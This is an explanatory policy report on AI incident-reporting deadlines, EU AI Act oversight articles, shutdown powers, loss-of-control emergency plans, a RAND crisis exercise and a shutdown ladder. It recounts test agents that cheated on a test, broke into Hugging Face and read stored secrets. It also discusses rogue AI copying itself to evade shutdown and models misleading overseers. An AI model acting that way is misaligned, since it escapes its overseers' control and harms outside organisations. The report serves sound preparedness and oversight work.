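But on 27 June the agents hadn't yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and these laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. To require a report that early, the laws would have to cover near misses, as aviation rules do. Even then, OpenAI's staff might not have filed one, because they had decided the test could continue.

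A deadline that runs from discovery also puts no pressure on a company to look for incidents. Anthropic found a January incident only in August, so such a deadline would have started running seven months after the incident.

The EU code partly deals with this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the code must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was the kind of public report that could have led OpenAI to its own agents, three days before the agents read the secrets stored in its systems.

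### Stopping, warning and learning

An incident report can help stop the incident, warn others who face the same danger, or help people learn from what went wrong. The deadlines suit some of these purposes much better than others.

Reporting deadlines do little to stop an incident, because the company running a system can usually switch it off much faster than an agency can respond to a report. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the provider takes its full 15 days to report, the official response may come 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident. The agents at Hugging Face took 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator access. California's 24-hour limit is the most useful of these deadlines, because police or emergency services may be able to move people out of danger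 even if they can't stop the AI.

Reports are much better suited to warning others. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and if OpenAI had waited the full 15 days, that search might have started two weeks later. New York's 72-hour deadline seems reasonable for this purpose, and 15 days seems too long.

However, Anthropic was responding to a public announcement. The information in a confidential report reaches nobody else until the agency passes it on. National authorities in the EU must notify the Commission immediately, but Article 73 sets no deadline for telling other companies. California's emergency services office is due to publish anonymised summaries once a year, which is far too slow to serve as a warning.

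Learning from an incident takes time, and a short deadline does little to help. Anthropic gave one explanation of its incidents in July and had revised it by September. The EU code allows for this. After the first report, companies send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Article 73 is weaker in this respect. It requires the provider to investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement to report the results. To protect the evidence, the provider must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might obscure the cause. Knight Capital's staff made this kind of change in 2012 when they removed the new code from seven working servers. Pausing a system usually leaves the evidence intact, so this rule shouldn't discourage a provider from pausing it first.

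Investigators also need records from before anyone noticed a problem. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to track relevant information continuously, because it is often scattered and may be gone by the time they learn of an incident.

### The case against shorter deadlines

A company often knows very little in the first few hours of an incident. OpenAI's staff didn't discover the link between their agents and Hugging Face until the day after the 19 July alert, so a report written that evening would have left out the most important fact. Staff might also have to write an early report while still trying to contain the incident.

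According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a key problem is that the threshold for a "serious" incident is hard to apply consistently. AI agents add another difficulty, since the harm may result from a model, a software tool and a set of permissions from different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it may be hard to establish what caused the harm and who was responsible.

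A cautious company facing a tight deadline and an unclear threshold will report everything. Suppose an agency's five analysts have about 100 working days between them each month. If the agency receives 20 reports a month, all of serious incidents, the analysts can spend five days on each. If companies report before they know whether an incident is serious, and only one in five turns out to be, the same 20 incidents arrive among 100 reports, and the analysts have one day for each report.

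The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom did work other than enforcement. A single incident may fall under several EU laws. Lawmakers have proposed a single place to file reports, but White & Case (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects it to have limited impact because it won't cover every law that applies.

These are good reasons not to demand a full explanation within a day, but much weaker objections to a short first notice stating what the company has seen, whether it is still happening and who else might be at risk. Article 73 already lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

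Companies may still hesitate to report early if they think the report will be used against them. The Commission says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. If it doesn't, a company may spend the first three days having lawyers revise a short report.

### Article 14 and the stop button

Reporting deadlines apply after something has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Article 14* is meant to help people intervene earlier. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice odd behavior, and reject or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

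For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which puts humans in the loop. For other systems, a human on the loop may be enough, but Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly that person must be able to respond.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these requirements are realistic for AI agents. They argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand what the system is doing in real time and can halt it or reverse what it has done. Either assumption may fail for an agent that works faster than people can read, especially if it interacts with other agents. They also note that the provider must design or recommend ways to oversee a system, but the Act doesn't clearly require the business using it to put the recommended measures in place.

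Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. They also found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

A person watching a fast agent is a poor safeguard, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act also allows measures built into the system, which could include approval steps and automatic stops. For example, nobody could follow a recruitment agent as it read 10,000 applications overnight, but the provider could make it hold all the rejection emails until someone had checked a sample the next morning. A mistake caught then would delay the applicants' replies by only a few hours.

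Article 14 lacks a test of whether people can respond in time, like the timed demonstrations the NRC wants for manual actions at nuclear plants. European standards bodies could add one to the technical standards they are writing for human oversight.

Many agents fall outside Article 14 because it applies only to high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents. EU law therefore probably would not have required a stop button for the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

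### Who can order a model switched off

In the EU, the rules depend on whether the problem is an AI system or the model inside it. If a national authority evaluates a risky system and finds that it violates the AI Act, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers are already using. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or remove the system. The Act sets no time limit for the evaluation.

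The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of systems that are part of very large online platforms. Grok on X seems to fit both categories. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate such a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, while the surge of Grok images lasted 11 days.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the article sets no deadline, and the AI Office may hold talks with the company before the Commission makes a request.

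These powers mainly concern products on the market. National authorities can suspend formal trials under real-world conditions, but the exclusion for research and testing would probably have put OpenAI's July test outside their powers.

Neither of the two US state laws gives officials a procedure for ordering a model switched off after they receive a report. Both laws rely on penalties instead, which in New York reach $1 million for a first violation. A state that wanted an immediate halt would probably have to ask a court, and even an emergency order can take days.

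The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover preparation rather than reporting or stopping an incident, and a voluntary agreement doesn't give officials the power to order a shutdown.

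The auditors could still be useful because they can look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. They could check whether a company can find every running copy of a model, which OpenAI couldn't do in July, or time its staff's response in an unannounced drill. This will depend on the standards and on how much the companies let them see. Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

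## Plans for shutting down an AI out of control

The AI laws of 2026 give officials few ways to have a model switched off quickly. Shutting one down would be even harder if no company could do it for them. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The July 2026 break-in was less serious because Hugging Face and OpenAI could still cut the agents off. Researchers have written emergency plans for a more serious incident, and US officials have rehearsed one in a simulation. The plans describe in detail what to switch off but rarely give a figure for how long people would have to do it.

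### What the plans assume about time

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) listed loss of control among the time-sensitive threats that the US government should prepare for. A year later, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers and governments still had no shared list of warning signs. Detection relied on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with few independent checks. Companies' safety policies also had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

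Without a threshold, staff who see something alarming first have to argue about whether it counts, and the time to decide may run out while they do. Somani and colleagues recommend containment that is "rapid and flexible" but don't say how rapid. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions, then test their models at set intervals. If an emergency happened anyway, the developer would suspend access to the model, and the companies that rent out computing power would cut off the hardware. One of their precedents is Google's decision in 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. But Google controlled that feature completely,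 so the case shows only that a company can switch off its own product.

They admit that they care more about prevention than response, so response gets less attention. They also want regulators to make these commitments binding, since companies can abandon voluntary ones. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for the emergency itself. It treats accidents differently from incidents in which an AI deliberately works against human control. For an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers that trigger automatically and reset easily. Against a hostile AI, officials would take increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a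 higher level, and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks, groups of data centres or robots. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people, to prevent something even worse.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although some incidents could move faster than people can decide. This is a serious gap for Class 2, which requires extremely confident verification. Gruetzemacher concedes that such verification may not come quickly. Officials would also have to know whether they were facing an accident or a hostile AI, and the two can look alike.

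After stopping the AI, officials would still need time to remove the threat before restoring networks. Otherwise they might have to start over, so a shutdown that takes an hour to order could last for weeks. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could badly disrupt supply chains.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action before the AI completes it. If they can't, the AI must slow down or its output must wait. A company whose staff need 30 minutes to check an alert could therefore hold an agent's payments for 30 minutes. The company then sets the delay by how long its staff need instead of guessing how much time they will have, but this works only while the AI runs on machines that the company controls.

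### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

In 2025 RAND simulated a crisis in which nobody had that control. It ran the exercise four times over two months, each time with different participants, who played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each session took two hours and required no preparation.

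Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted of 11 officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

The crisis began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants didn't know who was responsible or whether more attacks would follow.

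All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further aggression, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

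The second half of the exercise was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

Every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They all wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel for it should exist before a crisis. They also wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of what to unplug, and they doubted the government could carry out the shutdown. Two groups discussed the public's role without reaching agreement. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment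 needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this is a good way to reveal missing preparations, even though the crisis is fictional, as when four different groups ask for a shutdown plan and nobody has one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a separate simulation that April, about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every threat.

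RAND's exercise can't show how long a real response would take. The scenario's designers decided how fast the agents spread and that investigators would identify them within a week. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but by then the agents had already spread worldwide in the scenario. Nobody had to find a real server or persuade its owner to switch it off. RAND hopes to give later groups ready-made plans or faster ways to identify an attacker, which would at least show whether such help changes their decisions.

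### The shutdown ladder

RAND's participants wanted to shut down particular systems instead of everything at once. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options as a ladder from monitoring to cutting off grid electricity. The table adds another option, ending a single task. Some of the times in the table come from incidents in 2026, and the others are rough estimates.

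| Step | Who can take it | How long it takes | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one task | The developer or the business using the agent | Seconds with a working control; OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours in July because they investigated first | Work on that task |
| Revoke credentials and cut network access | The developer, cloud provider or account owner | Minutes for known accounts; longer if someone has to find them | Other programs that use the same accounts |
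| Stop a model | The developer | Minutes for known copies; OpenAI needed about ten days to find the last one | Every service built on the model |
| Power down a data centre | Its operator, or a court if the operator refuses | Minutes to hours if the operator agrees; days or more through a court | Every other customer in the building |
| Disrupt networks | Internet providers and exchanges | Unknown, because officials would have to reach many companies | Payments, phone calls and hospital systems |
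| Cut grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Unknown; backup power may keep the building running | Possibly homes and businesses nearby |

The lower steps are fairly easy when people know where the AI is running. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says, "You literally unplug a cable." *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for systems confined to data centres.

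People often don't know enough to choose a shutdown step. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, lists what someone has to find out before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that mechanism, how officials can reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked. A government could prepare the contact list years in advance, but it can't identify the source until the incident begins.

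The upper steps also raise legal problems. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI escaped tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut its power both quickly and lawfully. In their example, a mid-sized company runs a customised agent on rented machines, and over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. The original developer licensed the model to the company but has no way to stop the agent. Their conclusion concerns emergencies like this one, not the end of civilisation, when leaders might ignore the law.

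If the private companies involved won't act, officials would probably have to go to court. The emergency order in the ChatGPT stalking case took four days, which was unusually quick. Cutting the grid power might then achieve nothing, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would do better to get an order requiring the operator to switch off the machines from inside.

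Shutting down an AI can also do more harm than the AI itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a plan should identify which services must continue and provide independent ways to run them. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) gives businesses similar advice because a shutdown could interrupt their daily work. A hospital that can run on paper records for a day is safer in a shutdown and makes the shutdown easier to order. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to act sooner if they believe their country can survive the consequences, and wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power first.

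### Three extreme options

No single company or court could stop an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice, and found that none looked reliable.

The most destructive plan is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps of unknown length between them. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody could measure the effect without trying it. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the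 explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would avoid nuclear war but require control over far too many organisations. Many of the largest network providers are outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more centralised. Its top-level servers are run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Physically disconnecting the exchanges where networks meet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private cables and satellite links would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

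Vermeer's remaining option is to build specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These programs might cause less collateral damage, but nobody knows whether they would work, and they could also get out of control. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for removing an AI after people had contained it.

These findings apply only to the worst case. Vermeer excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and told Hall that local intervention could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. The global options are weak, which is a strong reason to act while the problem is still local.

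### Minutes or weeks

Those who expect a long window emphasise physical and economic limits. An AI needs chips and electricity, which cost money, and building a factory takes it longer than planning one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, partly because organisations adopt new technology slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control says that control is lost in stages. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and only later act against their wishes, which gives observers several chances to notice.

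The July break-in partly supports this view, since OpenAI had weeks in which it could have prevented the attack. But it didn't use that time, and the pace of agents trying to cheat on a test is weak evidence of how fast an AI with larger aims would act.

The opposing view starts from the fact that a model is a file, and computers can copy a file much faster than anyone can build a data centre. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, while one limited to 100 megabits a second needs about 22 hours. A developer can therefore gain most of a day by limiting how fast data can leave its servers.

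Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after an AI begins to operate independently, when it still depends on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places that could host one are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone detects it and orders a shutdown.

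Fast AI research could further shorten the time available to shut down a system. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems doing research eventually make about a year's worth of progress every week, even with a shortage of computing power slowing their experiments. At that pace, if an incident went unnoticed for weeks, the system that staff finally tried to stop could be much more capable than the one they had planned for. The pace of research wouldn't affect an incident that is over in an afternoon.

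Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different harms. The window for stopping an AI from leaving its developer's servers could well be minutes or hours. The window for preventing it from taking over factories or power plants is probably longer, though nobody has direct evidence. But if people miss the shorter window, the response may depend on dozens of companies and governments instead of one engineer, and reaching agreement could use up the extra time. Even people who expect a catastrophe to take weeks would therefore be safer planning for the short window.

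Some forms of loss of control have no obvious point at which to shut the AI down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes gradual disempowerment among the possibilities. People might hand more and more work to AI until they could no longer manage without it. An emergency shutdown plan would be of little use because no single event would trigger it.

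### Permission in advance and false alarms

Advance authorisation means deciding before an emergency who may stop what, and on what evidence, so that staff don't have to seek permission while harm is growing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this for tests inside one company. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors. Advance authorisation also helps with this problem, because an engineer with written permission to stop a model doesn't have to justify the cost during the emergency.

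The evidence needed to justify a shutdown depends on how much the shutdown would cost and how much harm it could prevent. If stopping costs C and would prevent harm H, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real emergency is greater than C/H. If pausing one model costs $1 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, the probability only needs to be about one in a thousand. If closing a country's networks costs $10 billion and could prevent $100 billion of damage, it needs to be at least one in ten. Engineers should therefore be free to pause a model on a weak suspicion, but shutting down a network should require stronger evidence.

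Gruetzemacher suggests a different threshold, under which severe measures are justified once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would. This is too late if harm is growing quickly. If damage starts at $10 million and doubles every day, it takes ten days to reach the cost of a $10 billion shutdown. If the shutdown then takes two more days to work, the damage reaches about $41 billion. Officials need to compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage they expect, even though a forecast is easier to get wrong than an estimate of damage already done.

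False alarms are a danger because a catastrophe may look ordinary at first. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) note in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* that a major cyberattack is hard to distinguish from a routine one in its early stages. In RAND's exercise, uncertainty about further attacks pushed participants towards more aggressive and disruptive action. Real officials who reacted that way to an ordinary attack could do more damage than the attackers, especially if they also blamed the wrong country.

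Automatic shutdown is faster still but has the same problem. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could be made to stop working unless they received a signal from the authorities every minute. If each of 1,000 data centres lost the signal by mistake once in ten years, there would be about two false shutdowns a week. A single fault at the signal's source could shut them all down at once. The system would also be an attractive target for hackers. Participants in two of RAND's sessions worried about the security and civil rights risks of building shutdown switches into many products.

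Gruetzemacher generally wants automatic stops only for the less severe classes of response, because a false alarm that cut off electricity would be catastrophic. That seems right, and software could safely end a task or isolate one group of machines, as long as staff could quickly reconnect them.

For intermediate steps, a law could let a designated official order a data centre to isolate particular machines for a limited time, such as 48 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. If the order were a mistake, the operator would lose two days of business. In a real emergency, the machines would be offline while the court considered the evidence. National leaders would still have to decide on wider shutdowns, preferably after an independent check.

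Governments haven't settled on an approach. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "we always have something to stop them", but the findings about US power law make that look optimistic. Hall reports that a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in mid-September. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that month, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

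Drills are a cheap way to test a shutdown plan. Somani and colleagues want developers to hold them regularly, and Zhang and colleagues recommend discussion exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Discussion can show whether people know their roles, but it takes a practical test to show how long a shutdown takes. A developer could start harmless copies of a model around its systems and time how long its staff need to find and stop them all. A data centre could switch off one room, including its backup power. Hawaii's false missile warning in 2018 began with an exercise, so organisers should tell outsiders that it is a drill and have a tested way to cancel any alert.
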